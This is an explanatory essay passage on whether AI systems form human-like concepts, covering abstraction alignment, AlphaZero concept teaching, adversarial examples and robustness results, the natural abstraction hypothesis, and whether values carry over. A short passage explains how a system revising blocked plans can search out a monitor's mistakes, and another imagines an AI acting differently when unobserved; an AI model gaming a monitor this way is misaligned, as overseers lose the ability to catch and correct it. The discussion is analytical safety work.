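*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) uses a model's uncertainty to test whether the model organises concepts as people do. The method starts with a human-made hierarchy in which, for example, oaks and maples are trees, and trees and lamp posts are objects. It then measures how much of the model's uncertainty the hierarchy explains.

Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to a picture showing an oak and 50% to it showing a maple. It has 1 bit of uncertainty about the species but none about whether the picture shows a tree, so its confusion fits the human hierarchy. If the probability is split between an oak and a lamp post, the uncertainty disappears only at the very general level of "object". An ordinary accuracy score would count both mistakes equally. In the warehouse, confusing a sprained ankle with a broken one would matter much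 less than confusing a broken ankle with a rest break.

When Boggust and colleagues evaluated the method with experts, it distinguished errors that had seemed similar and suggested improvements to the human hierarchies. The method can reveal recurring mismatches across a whole dataset, but people must first write down the relevant concepts. It therefore can't describe a concept that people don't have.

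### Concepts that people lack

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, H and M. Most interpretability research looks for human concepts inside machines, so it examines only the overlap. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) argues that unexpected machine behaviour is likely to come from M − H, the machine knowledge that humans lack. Kim's example is move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move that players still struggle to learn from.

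Kim compares the problem to explaining the Korean word *jeong*, an affection between liking and love that grows slowly and is never romantic. Someone from another culture can learn the concept but needs a lot of context. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives similar reason to hope that we could learn many of the concepts that an advanced AI has and we lack.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They looked for directions in its internal activity that were stronger in the lines of play it chose than in those it rejected. To find concepts that people might not know, they kept directions that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games. They also required that another network could learn each concept from examples, a test that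 eliminated 96 per cent of the candidates, according to Kim.

Four grandmasters then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any verbal explanation, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
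| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

In total, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that looked harmless. The advance weakened the black king's position enough that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The grandmaster who attempted this puzzle had chosen a more natural bishop move, but called AlphaZero's idea "clever" after seeing it.

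The results suggest that experts can learn some of a machine's unfamiliar concepts from very few examples, but the evidence is limited. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle, and the two tests may have differed in difficulty. No comparison group took both tests without studying the solutions. The players may partly have learned that AlphaZero tends to play surprising moves.

At least one lesson failed, as a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle about giving up material to gain space, but rejected the right move in a later puzzle on the same theme. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often combines familiar chess concepts in unfamiliar ways, and gives less weight than people do to rules such as keeping the king safe. If so, much of what it has learned may consist of different priorities, which people could describe in their existing vocabulary. Schut and colleagues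 kept only concepts that another network could learn, so the experiment doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are too hard to teach.

### What adversarial examples show

All these comparisons use inputs that nobody designed to cause disagreement. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model give the wrong answer. For example, an altered picture may still look like a dog to any person while a classifier labels it a car with high confidence.

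Random changes of the same size rarely do this. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture by either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and labels the picture "car" if the total is high enough. Changing every number by 0.03 in a random direction typically moves the total by about 0.17. But if an attacker chooses every direction so that the total goes up, it rises by about 9.2, or 55 times as much. Real classifiers are more complicated, but an attacker with access to the network can still calculate which way to push each number.

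Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) argue in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that adversarial examples exist because a classifier learns something slightly different from what people mean by a label. It learns from pictures and their correct labels, which don't fully convey how people choose a label. Its rule agrees with the human one on nearly all ordinary pictures, but an attacker looks for pictures where the two differ.

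Fort and Lakshminarayanan point out that attacks designed for one network often fool others with different designs, but don't fool people to a comparable degree. Independent random errors would not carry over like this, which is evidence against the view that the classifier has the human concept and merely makes mistakes in applying it. The networks seem to share a systematic difference from people, so similarity between models is poor evidence of similarity to us.

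A network that gives the wrong answer may nevertheless represent the human concept internally. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered pictures to fool the final layer, most earlier layers still represented the original object. A monitor that read an earlier layer could detect such an attack, but an attacker who knew about the monitor could target that layer instead. In the experiments, directly attacking a layer reduced its accuracy to zero.

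### Classifiers that see several resolutions

People recognise objects at different distances and levels of blur, while a standard classifier is given one sharp picture. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore gave a classifier four versions of each picture at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with small random shifts and noise. An attacker then has to find one change that works at every resolution. The researchers also combined predictions from several layers using a rule called CrossMax, which prevents a single overconfident layer from determining the answer.

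Their best system without special training against attacks classified about 72 per cent of CIFAR-10's small pictures correctly under a standard set of attacks, which could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the figure was about 48 per cent.

Many of the attacks that still worked also looked meaningful to people. The 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of an attack that turns a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the cloud's white pixels as snow. If all successful attacks were like this, the classifier's mistakes would be much less worrying, because fooling it would require making the picture look more like the wrong object to people too.

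However, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found that the original tests were too weak. The defence's random changes and CrossMax made it hard for the attack program to find effective attacks, although they existed. Zhang and colleagues designed attacks against a version without CrossMax, averaging over the randomness, and then used them on the full system. These attacks reduced the accuracy of the publicly available version from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 48 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-100.

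Some, but not all, of the stronger attacks still produced meaningful changes. (The figures here come from a corrected version of the re-evaluation. Fort found a bug in an earlier version that had allowed changes larger than the limit.) Showing a classifier several resolutions may still make its concepts more like ours, and Zhang and colleagues think the idea is useful for understanding and generating images. But the result doesn't show that the classifier's concepts match ours closely enough to withstand an attack.

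### Robustness in 2026

The most reliable practical defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack a network during training and teach it the correct answers for the altered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 such models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest entries date from 2024. The most robust model on the CIFAR-10 picture set classifies 93.6 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly and 75.3 per cent under attack. The best model without this training reaches 99.5 per cent on ordinary pictures, so robustness still comes with lower accuracy. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied set, the 30 robust models average 73 per cent on ordinary pictures and 47 per cent under attack, even though the attacks there can change each colour value by only 4 steps.

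These scores measure whether a classifier's answer stays the same when a picture changes slightly, which isn't the same as having the human concept. Some earlier studies found that images designed to influence adversarially trained networks also influence people and produce predictable responses in monkeys' brains, but these effects require only partial agreement between the networks and the brains.

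Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) designed a more demanding test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to search for pictures that two of them confidently labelled differently, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 pictures, with ten judgements per picture.

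The classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would. Participants agreed with the majority of the other participants about 86 per cent of the time, so most pictures weren't ambiguous to people.

The average had to be 50 per cent, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with each choice a person makes. One of the four could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none did. The result for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to create the pictures, is more informative. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. These pictures are unusually difficult, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary ones.

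Training on human judgements may help somewhat. The models that Muttenthaler and colleagues trained this way improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that often mislead classifiers. But nobody had optimised those photographs against the new models. Some defences can also prove that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the model's answer. Such a proof doesn't show that the original answer was right or cover entirely new pictures like those of Reznik and colleagues.

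### Why average agreement is not enough

A safety guarantee has to cover optimised inputs because an AI system that plans is a kind of optimiser. Like the managers in Wentworth's Soviet factory, it may find plans that score well by its own measure but badly by ours, even without an attacker. Fort and Lakshminarayanan connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

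Average agreement helps less the more options the system searches. Suppose it misjudges one plan in a million. If it draws N plans at random and chooses the one with the highest score, the chance that it chooses a misjudged plan is at most N in a million, or 0.1 per cent for 1,000 plans. For 10 million plans, that limit exceeds 100 per cent and so guarantees nothing, and if the misjudged plans get the highest scores, the system will choose one more than 99.99 per cent of the time. An attacker who can push each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture up or down can choose from 2^3,072 pictures, so even an extremely low average error rate offers no protection.

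The translation theorems bound only average errors, so they have this limitation too. To guarantee safety, we would need to bound the error for every plan the search can reach, or limit the search so that the average error is small enough.

A monitor can have the same problem. If a system revises a blocked plan until the monitor accepts it, the system is in effect searching for the monitor's mistakes. Training a model to avoid triggering the monitor would be a much more thorough search. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting the number of retries and not training on the monitor's output.

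## Does convergence come from the world or from similar learners?

Neural networks' concepts partly resemble one another's and partly resemble people's. There are two possible explanations. The world's structure may lead any capable mind to certain concepts, in which case a future AI should share them however developers build it. Or today's networks may have similar concepts because they are similar learners trained on similar data, in which case a new design could produce different ones. The evidence mostly fits both explanations. The first is strongest for concepts that help any mind predict physical events, and weaker for concepts that depend on a mind's own senses, goals or way of thinking.

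### The case for the world

Chan, Lang and Jenner use the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat to explain why different minds might need the same summaries. The mouse doesn't need to track how each of the cat's hairs moves, because the effects of single hairs disappear in noise before they reach it, but the cat's position and direction still matter. A flea looking for a host has different aims, but it also needs the cat's position.

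A simple model shows how noise does this. Suppose one part of a system passes a yes-or-no fact along a chain of neighbours, with a 10 per cent chance of error at each step. After ten steps the answer is right only 55 per cent of the time, so less than 0.01 bits of information are left. But if 10,001 parts hold the same fact and pass it along separate chains, a majority vote at the end is almost never wrong. Physical influence also passes between neighbours, so distant observers can recover facts that many parts share and very little else, whatever they want to know.

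Brains and computers also can't track every particle around them, so they have to leave out almost everything. They lose the least by leaving out information that noise would destroy anyway.

If this is right, even aliens should understand much of the world as we do. A reply in the discussion of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project update* imagines aliens who do physics in a radically different way. Their predictions would still have to respect the conservation of energy and the increase of entropy, at least implicitly, or they would be wrong. Much of the internal structure of their physics should also match ours, because locality limits how their minds can compute too.

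The strong view covers only some conceivable minds. According to Chan, Lang and Jenner, Wentworth's working hypothesis in 2023 was that it applies to "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". These systems have many interacting parts and develop through many small improvements, as brains did through evolution and neural networks do through training.

Animals provide some evidence that convergence comes from the world. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at particular angles, but only some species arrange these neurons in the pinwheel pattern found in the primate visual cortex. Edge detectors are also close to the best possible way to encode an image, so their recurrence is weak evidence that minds will share a concept like "dog" or "danger".

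### Sharks, dolphins and concepts

Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because both need to swim fast without wasting energy. Biologists call this convergent evolution. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, published in May 2026, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit proposes that learners' concepts converge in the same way when the learners have similar data, pressures and tasks, and when only a limited range of solutions works.

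Convergence in biology often depends on another feature the animals share. The shark's body plan requires a backbone. Squid hunt in the same water but have no backbone, and they look nothing like sharks. Kulveit expects that shared concepts also depend on features the learners share, such as their architecture.

The hypothesis still predicts a lot of agreement. Computation costs energy everywhere, so every mind benefits from compressing what it knows. Kulveit imagines aliens landing on Earth and expects them to share more of our concepts the more they have in common with us:

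| What the aliens share with us | Concepts they should also share |
|---|---|
| The same physics | Arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, cause and effect |
| Also a similar size and similar surroundings | Solids, liquids, containers, tools, obstacles, markets |
| Also the study of Earth, or training on human data | Apples, chairs, money, smiles, promises |

Kulveit and Wentworth would probably agree about most of this table, but they differ over what current evidence shows. Both hypotheses predict that similar networks trained on similar data will form similar concepts, so observing this doesn't favour the stronger hypothesis. Kulveit accepts that natural latents explain some convergence, where the world itself supplies a stable summary. But the theorems don't establish which concepts a particular learner will use, or whether those concepts will persist under a change of architecture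 or strong optimisation.

Kulveit's main example is Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution classifier. Stronger attacks removed most of its robustness, so it doesn't show that this change of architecture was enough to produce human-like concepts. Ordinary classifiers support Kulveit's general point better, because they learn from human photographs and labels but still disagree with people about adversarial examples.

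One commenter on the essay replied that the relevant pressures are nearly universal, since almost any mind has to predict well while using little time and memory. If so, requiring "similar pressures" excludes very few minds, and the two hypotheses make nearly the same predictions. The commenter added that if agents had to share more pressures than these to converge, the hypothesis would be too weak to be worth caring about.

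This is a good reply as far as physical objects are concerned. But how much effort a task takes depends on the machine. A pocket calculator easily multiplies ten-digit numbers, while a person finds that hard but recognises a friend's face at a glance. Two minds under the same pressure to save effort might therefore prefer different summaries. Chan, Lang and Jenner also cite an experiment by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda in which networks learned to combine mathematical operations. Even with the same architecture and the same order of training data, different networks learned different representations, in different orders, although all of them may have captured the same information.

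Another exchange under the essay concerned whether the world determines which things are similar. Two colours can be close when described by amounts of red, green and blue, but far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. If concepts are clusters of similar things, minds that measure similarity differently could form different concepts. A defender replied with the example of dots drawn from two bell curves on a page that is then stretched and bent until no clusters are visible. One can still infer which curve each dot probably came from, because bending the page destroys no information. But the defender admitted that the human eye can't do this, so the concept forms only in a mind that can undo the bending.

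### Do concepts depend on senses and goals?

Alfred Harwood, in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), argues that when systems share concepts, it is almost entirely because they are alike. Suppose two systems watch the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. The first forms a concept of blue and the second doesn't. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis could fairly say that the second system never received the relevant data. But Harwood thinks they will have to make similar exceptions for differences in surroundings, physical limits and goals. A hypothesis that applied only to systems alike in every respect would be trivial.

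To isolate the effect of goals, Harwood describes a game on a six-by-six board whose squares start out black or white at random. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square it is on. System A scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. System B scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. Either system could store a separate rule for each square and colour, 72 rules in all. If its program has to be short, A can use four rules based on the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B can use four based on "rim" and "middle".

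The two sets of concepts are unrelated. Knowing which half a square is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim, because 10 of the 18 squares in each half are on the rim. The systems have the same senses, world and memory limits, so only their goals explain the difference.

However, the game is stronger evidence against the broad claim that minds use the same concepts than against the theory of natural latents. The starting colours are random, so no square reveals anything about any other, and the only natural latent on the board is a constant. The game shows that minds also form concepts for which the theorems give no guarantee, and people surely have many of these.

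One reply to Harwood puts both systems on the same board, so that A has to predict what B will do and therefore has a reason to learn "rim" and "middle". An AI that has to predict people would have a similar reason to learn the concepts they act on. Harwood had considered a related case, in which honeybees dance to tell each other where nectar is. People can learn what the dance means, but this took years of study by researchers who wanted to understand bees, so Harwood objects to calling it natural convergence. The difference matters for the warehouse because engineers need a concept of harm that the AI already has, rather than one it could learn if it tried.

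The fullest reply in the comments accepts that the systems must interact with mostly the same environment, but rejects Harwood's other conditions:

- Senses can differ, but the more they differ, the more capable the systems must be before they converge. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts once people could build instruments to detect them.
- Goals and physical limits can differ too, provided that they reward general-purpose abilities and the systems actually acquire them. If such systems still failed to converge, the hypothesis would be false.
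- A system could avoid natural abstractions by simulating everything in full detail, but it might need exponentially more computation or data. Predictions that are both cheap and correct have to use them.

This makes the hypothesis testable and limits it to highly capable, general systems. Weaker systems may each use a different subset of the shared abstractions. Another commenter mentions deaf-blind people who learn to understand speech by touching the speaker's face and go on to use the same concepts as everyone else. The example shows that senses matter less than one might think, but these learners have human brains and human teachers.

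Wentworth has also answered the objection about goals. Suppose someone cares only about where one particular gas molecule will be a minute from now. The motion is chaotic, so realistic measurements of the molecules won't help, and the best available forecast still uses only the usual summaries, such as the volume of the container. A goal can therefore make some summaries irrelevant, but it doesn't create new ones. Wentworth accepts that the list of useful summaries depends on what an observer can measure. The hope is that general-purpose minds keep building better instruments until their lists largely agree.

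More capable minds may not always agree more. *Natural Abstraction*, a mathematical essay about which summaries agents with different goals would prefer, includes toy cases in which the agents share a favourite summary and others in which they don't. Sometimes a shared favourite exists only at some levels of capability, and the best summary for a small mind can have nothing in common with the best one for a larger mind. A superhuman AI might then abandon a concept it once shared with us because it had room for a better one. Nobody knows how often this happens outside toy cases.

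### Physics and human-made data

A gas is the standard example of a system where concepts come from the world, but critics say that the observer has to make choices even here. To calculate the entropy of a gas, physicists divide the continuous range of possible positions and velocities into small cells, and the laws of motion don't determine their size. Halving the cells' width along each coordinate adds one bit of entropy per coordinate.

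Other links between physical theories also involve choices. To prove that Einstein's theory of gravity turns into Newton's at low speeds and in weak fields, physicists first rewrite Newton's theory in a geometric form he never used. They must then decide which quantities the approximation should preserve. Some critics conclude that physics is a patchwork of theories, each suited to its own scale, so a mind that worked at another scale might have little use for our concepts.

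The objection about entropy is weaker against natural latents than it looks, because a natural latent has to explain the information that two separate chunks of a gas share. This shared information usually settles at a fixed value as the cells shrink, while the entropy of the gas grows without limit. If a gas of molecules and a gas of light are in contact for long enough, they reach the same temperature, and measuring either one reveals it. This is one reply to critics who ask what temperature could be a summary of, since the two gases have no particles in common. The choice of scale is a more serious problem, because the theorems leave it to the observer.

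People chose what today's AI systems learn from. Our cameras record the narrow band of light that we can see, at speeds that suit our eyes, and people decide what is worth photographing or writing about. A vision model and a language model may agree about cars because both learned how people depict cars. Combining more datasets only partly reduces this human influence, since people designed the instruments behind all of them. A model that learned only from protein folding or from maps of galaxies might form concepts with no everyday counterpart.

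Under this explanation, systems that learn from human data may go on learning human concepts, but the match may last only as long as developers keep using that data. This supports a weaker guarantee than if the world fixed the concepts, in which case the match should survive a new way of training.

Philosophers also ask how to tell what a representation is about. In *The Concept of Representation in ML* (July 2026), Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren apply a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in a mind becomes active whenever the mind sees a dog, and occasionally when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might mean "dog", in which case the mind is sometimes wrong, or it might mean "dog or badly lit horse", in which case the mind is always right. Correlations between the state and the world can't show which meaning is correct, and neither can finding the same state in a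 second network.

Landau and Keren think a better answer depends on function, meaning what the rest of the system does with the state and how that use has contributed to the system's success. On this view, two networks with matching activity could have different concepts if they used that activity differently. Convergence would then show that the networks had developed similar useful structures, but not that they had learned the structure of reality.

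Natural latents are a partial reply. A badly lit horse may look like a dog, but it doesn't bark. A state that can be inferred from either sight or sound alone is therefore a better candidate for "dog" than one that depends on appearance alone. The reply fails when sight and sound mislead in the same way, as when a recording of barking plays beside a cardboard dog.

### Yudkowsky's alien concepts

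Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended a much more pessimistic view. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth quotes Yudkowsky's description of AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale", with thoughts that would not translate well into human ones. Wentworth takes this as a rejection of the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for the concepts that matter, and works out what would follow if human concepts had no faithful translation into a powerful AI's ontology:

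- Developers could not give the AI human values.
- They could not make it corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, unless corrigibility turned out to be natural enough to translate even into an alien ontology.
- An AI that wanted to keep humans around would apply its own concept of "humans", and might replace us with something cheaper that fitted it.
- Interpretability would find only loose correlations that failed in new situations, and better tools wouldn't solve the problem.

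In such a world, Wentworth would find a 99 per cent chance of doom reasonable. The argument is deliberately simplified. In Wentworth's fuller version, a translation exists but is very long in the AI's internal language, so developers would have to specify it very precisely. A concept that took a million bits to describe would need about a million correct yes-or-no choices.

Yudkowsky's comment under the post is more moderate than the quotation. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, and he expects some agreement between AI and human concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world. He expects more mismatch for concepts about what one can do with things, and the most for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works.

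Yudkowsky gives the example of "easy to understand." A person might call a proof easy because it takes little effort, but an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them. But Yudkowsky adds that the concept may be general enough for a translation to exist.

This brings Yudkowsky closer to Kulveit than the word "alien" suggests, since both expect AI and human concepts to agree most about basic physics and less where concepts depend on the learner. Yudkowsky also guesses that he and Wentworth disagree mostly about whether developers could robustly point an AI at a goal even if a translation existed. Wentworth doubts that they disagree about this, because he has no confidence that ordinary training could do it either.

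One reader objected that an AI with completely alien concepts could not understand our books or equations and would have to rediscover science. This is a strong argument against the most extreme version of the view, since language models plainly can use human science, but it doesn't show that they think in human concepts when they pursue their own goals. Another reader compared an AI to an actor who plays a killer convincingly without really understanding the urge to kill.

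An extreme case shows why that could matter. Suppose an AI models everything as quantum fields and has learned to predict whether its human overseer will approve of a plan. While the overseer is present, their actual judgment determines whether the prediction is correct. When nobody is there to judge, "what the overseer would approve of" means whatever the AI's internal representation of the overseer implies. Many different representations could have fitted the training data, and anyone relying on the natural abstraction hypothesis is betting that the AI will learn the one we would recognise as a person.

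### Experiments that could separate these views

Most existing comparisons change the network but still use human data, so researchers can't tell from them whether the world or the data produced the agreement. A better experiment would keep the world the same and change the learner, one feature at a time. For example, one network could learn from ordinary video of a warehouse, while others learned from radar, heat or echoes in the same building, all without human labels. Researchers could then check whether each network had a signal for "person".

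| What researchers change | If the world fixes the concepts | If similar learners explain the match |
|---|---|---|
| The senses | Agreement grows as the networks become more capable | Large differences remain even between capable networks |
| The architecture | Most concepts survive | Some concepts disappear along with the feature they depend on |
| The goal, by small steps | Concepts come from a fixed stock, so they change in jumps | Concepts can slide gradually from one to another |
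| The source of the data, from human-made to non-human | Concepts for the same objects still appear | Concepts drift away from human ones |

The test of goals may be the most revealing, because the reply to Harwood predicts that capable systems will draw on a discrete set of concepts rather than a continuum. It would count strongly against the hypothesis if small changes in what a network had to control in a gearbox shifted its main concept gradually from the gear's speed, through a continuous range of blends of speed and temperature, to temperature alone. Harwood reports that Alex Altair, another researcher, suggested making this precise by measuring how much a system's concepts change as its goals change, and asking whether only enormous differences in goals produce large differences in concepts.

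The tasks would have to reward general ability, or a defender of natural abstractions could dismiss any failure to converge. One option is a rich game in which players learn what counts as winning only near the end, so they have to gather information and resources useful for many possible goals. Harwood's board is too simple for this, since its squares start out with nothing in common.

Researchers should compare the machines with people as well as with each other. One sceptic expects very powerful AIs to converge on similar ways of modelling the world that differ from ours. As AIs became more capable, their models would then grow more similar to each other and less similar to ours. That result would fit the claim that the world shapes concepts, but it wouldn't help anyone who needed an AI's concept of harm to match the human one.

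## Are values and agents the kind of concept that would carry over?

Temperature, the standard example of a natural latent, fits the theory almost perfectly. But safety arguments need concepts like "person", "agent", "harm" and "good", which tend to fit less well the more they depend on what people want. This is because sensors can record only partial evidence of what people want.

| Concept | Possible observables | Does each reveal the concept alone? | Does the concept explain what they share? |
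|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Two distant chunks of a gas | Yes, almost exactly | Yes, at equilibrium |
| A person is present | Sight, sound, heat, weight on the floor | Usually | Partly; build and age also connect them |
| An agent is present | Behaviour in two different situations | Often, if both give it a reason to adapt | Partly; its goal and abilities also matter |
| Harm | A wound and the victim's later account | Only if the wound shows and the victim can report it | Partly; the type of injury also matters |
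| Good | Moral judgements from two groups of people | In easy cases | Probably not; shared history and interests also matter |

### Persons and harm

A camera, a microphone, a heat sensor and a pressure mat can each reveal that somebody is in a warehouse aisle, so "person" is close to redundant in ordinary cases. It mediates less well, because even when we know a person is there, heavy footsteps make a deep voice more likely, since large men tend to have both. This weaker mediation doesn't matter much, because Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem requires only that the human concept be redundant.

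Even redundancy fails at a finer scale. In the discussion of *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a commenter points out that you can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant. The theory's developers agreed that strict redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. They would like a condition such as "most random samples of 2 per cent of the atoms reveal the dog", but the obvious version has a loophole, because one can scramble a message across many variables so that any 2 per cent of them reveal it and any smaller sample reveals nothing. This scrambling needs enormous variables, so limiting their size might close the loophole. Engineers can avoid the problem by using sensors that each capture a large part of the body.

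Moral status is more difficult. In *Dialogue*, a 2026 conversation about whether a natural abstraction of good exists, the AI researchers David Dalrymple (known as davidad) and Gabriel Alfour disagree about abortion. Dalrymple thinks that a fetus has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks and a great deal once it could survive outside the womb. Alfour doubts that survival is the right dividing line, since most babies could not survive without their parents either. They could agree on what every scan shows and still disagree about moral weight, so additional sensors would not settle the question. "Living human body" is a good candidate for a natural latent, but people still have to decide which bodies count as persons.

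Harm raises a similar problem, because a surgeon and an attacker can make the same cut. The injury is visible in the wound, the limp and the X-ray. To know whether the cut was a harm, we also need to know what would have happened without it and whether the person agreed to it. In a warehouse, engineers could largely avoid this question by monitoring for injuries, since nobody there wants to be injured. A system that advises hospitals would need the more difficult concept of harm.

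### Finding agents from statistics

An agent is, roughly, something that acts to achieve a goal. Several researchers have tried to define agents by how a system relates statistically to its surroundings, without deciding in advance which systems are agents.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of living things uses Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that make everything inside them independent of everything outside, as a cell's membrane roughly does. This is the mediation condition applied to a boundary. The condition picks out objects in general, since a stone's surface also separates its inside from the world. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg et al., 2022) adds that a blanket in a statistical model need not be a physical boundary.

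*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two descriptions of a system, one in which it pursues a goal and one in which it only turns inputs into outputs. Suppose a robot can move in four directions, and ten moves in a row bring it closer to a charger. If each move had a 90 per cent chance under the goal-seeking description and a 25 per cent chance under random movement, the ten moves would be 3.6¹⁰, or about 370,000, times as likely under the goal-seeking description. A long list of rules could predict the moves equally well, so the comparison also has to penalise complicated descriptions.

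*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A mouse is an agent because it will learn to turn right if it stops finding cheese on the left, but a stone is not, because it rolls downhill whatever is at the bottom. The paper provides a procedure for finding agents through experiments, once someone has chosen the variables. Passive recordings are generally not enough, because the definition concerns what a system would do if its actions had different consequences.

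These definitions make "agent" a plausible shared concept, since a system that adapts in one situation will often adapt in others. They don't show that trained networks have the concept. It is also easier to recognise an agent than to say what it wants. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* gives the example of a thermostat. We could say it wants its sensor, the room or the whole world to be at a certain temperature. When it breaks, we could say it has changed its mind or that it would want to be repaired. The commenter thinks a superintelligent AI would have the same freedom in interpreting us. People provide much more evidence of what they want than a thermostat does, including explanations and regrets, but that evidence may still fit several sets of goals.

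### What people value, and human values

Wentworth distinguishes the things people value, such as other people, trees and friendship, from "human values" as a single concept. A network could represent everything we care about and still have no quantity that ranks outcomes as we would.

Many of the things people value are good candidates for natural latents. One tree gives information about other trees, and messages, visits and favours are all evidence of a friendship. Wentworth originally estimated, as a personal judgement, about a 70 per cent chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. In a later comment, Wentworth raised the estimate to at least 85 per cent but was less certain that human values are themselves a natural abstraction. Wentworth wrote of human values in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, published in November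 2025, that we don't even know "whether they're A Thing at all".

One reason values may not carry over is that people's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines someone who wants ghosts to be happy, although there are no ghosts for an AI to help. An AI that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, but the person's goal may have no meaning in a more accurate one.

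Other goals concern things the person will never observe. Someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. An AI that learned only from people's reactions could confuse the friend's happiness with the person's belief in it. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. People rank worlds low when the pictures show mass graves, but don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI could conclude that people mainly want to keep atrocities out of the news.

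### Values that leave no trace

People may also care about what they would want if they thought about it for longer. Suppose a worker who reflected would be equally likely to prefer shorter hours or higher pay, but the worker never thinks about it, and nothing they say or do depends on the answer. Nothing observable reduces the 1 bit of uncertainty about this preference, so the preference isn't redundant and the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

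In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx describes the "value generalization problem" of predicting people's other values from the few that their actions reveal. De Font-Reaulx argues that values have a rational structure that lets us infer some from others. For example, someone who values a friend's health probably also values the medicine the friend needs.

What people would value on reflection may show up in their current behavior more than the worker's case suggests. A commenter on Wentworth's post about Yudkowsky points out that students' mistakes are easier to predict if you know the right answer. Similarly, people often try to explain what they would want if they were wiser and more consistent, and an AI could predict these attempts better if it knew what they would want in that case. The same commenter finds it possible to guess what a young cousin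 will value as an adult.

Another commenter replied that people's wishes may be too inconsistent to lead to any particular conclusion. If so, there would be no right answer for the AI to learn. The student analogy is most convincing for questions that people have already begun to think about. It gives little reason to expect an AI to know what we would conclude about questions nobody has considered.

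### Goodness as something people teach

In the 2025 post, Wentworth says that a person's values are whatever they feel yearning for when they imagine it. He uses "goodness" to mean the messages people spread about what others should value. Some of these messages, such as "don't steal", help people trust one another, while others mainly make children easier to manage. Wentworth thinks these messages do not match people's actual values very well.

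Several readers objected to Wentworth's definition of values. One considers helping sick friends a value, but feels only annoyance at the thought of delivering groceries to them. Another asked about a sadist who enjoys torturing animals and has learned from everyone else that this is wrong. Wentworth accepted that, under this definition, torture is among the sadist's values and the reasons to refrain are mostly practical, such as keeping friends.

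Whether or not Wentworth's definitions are right, the distinction matters for AI. Laws, sermons, novels and parents' advice teach much of the same content, so what people call good could be roughly redundant across large bodies of text, which would make it useful for a language model to learn. Text contains less evidence of people's private yearnings. An AI may therefore be most likely to share with us the moral concept our societies teach, which is not necessarily what we would want the AI to pursue.

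### Moral disagreement and the shared menu

Wentworth considers differences between cultures the main kind of argument against treating human values as a natural abstraction. Suppose an AI's latent mediates exactly between the moral judgements of two cultures, and the AI expects the cultures to disagree in one case out of ten. Under the theorem for readings that sometimes disagree, the latent could still leave up to 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the first culture would call something good, almost half the maximum for a yes-or-no question.

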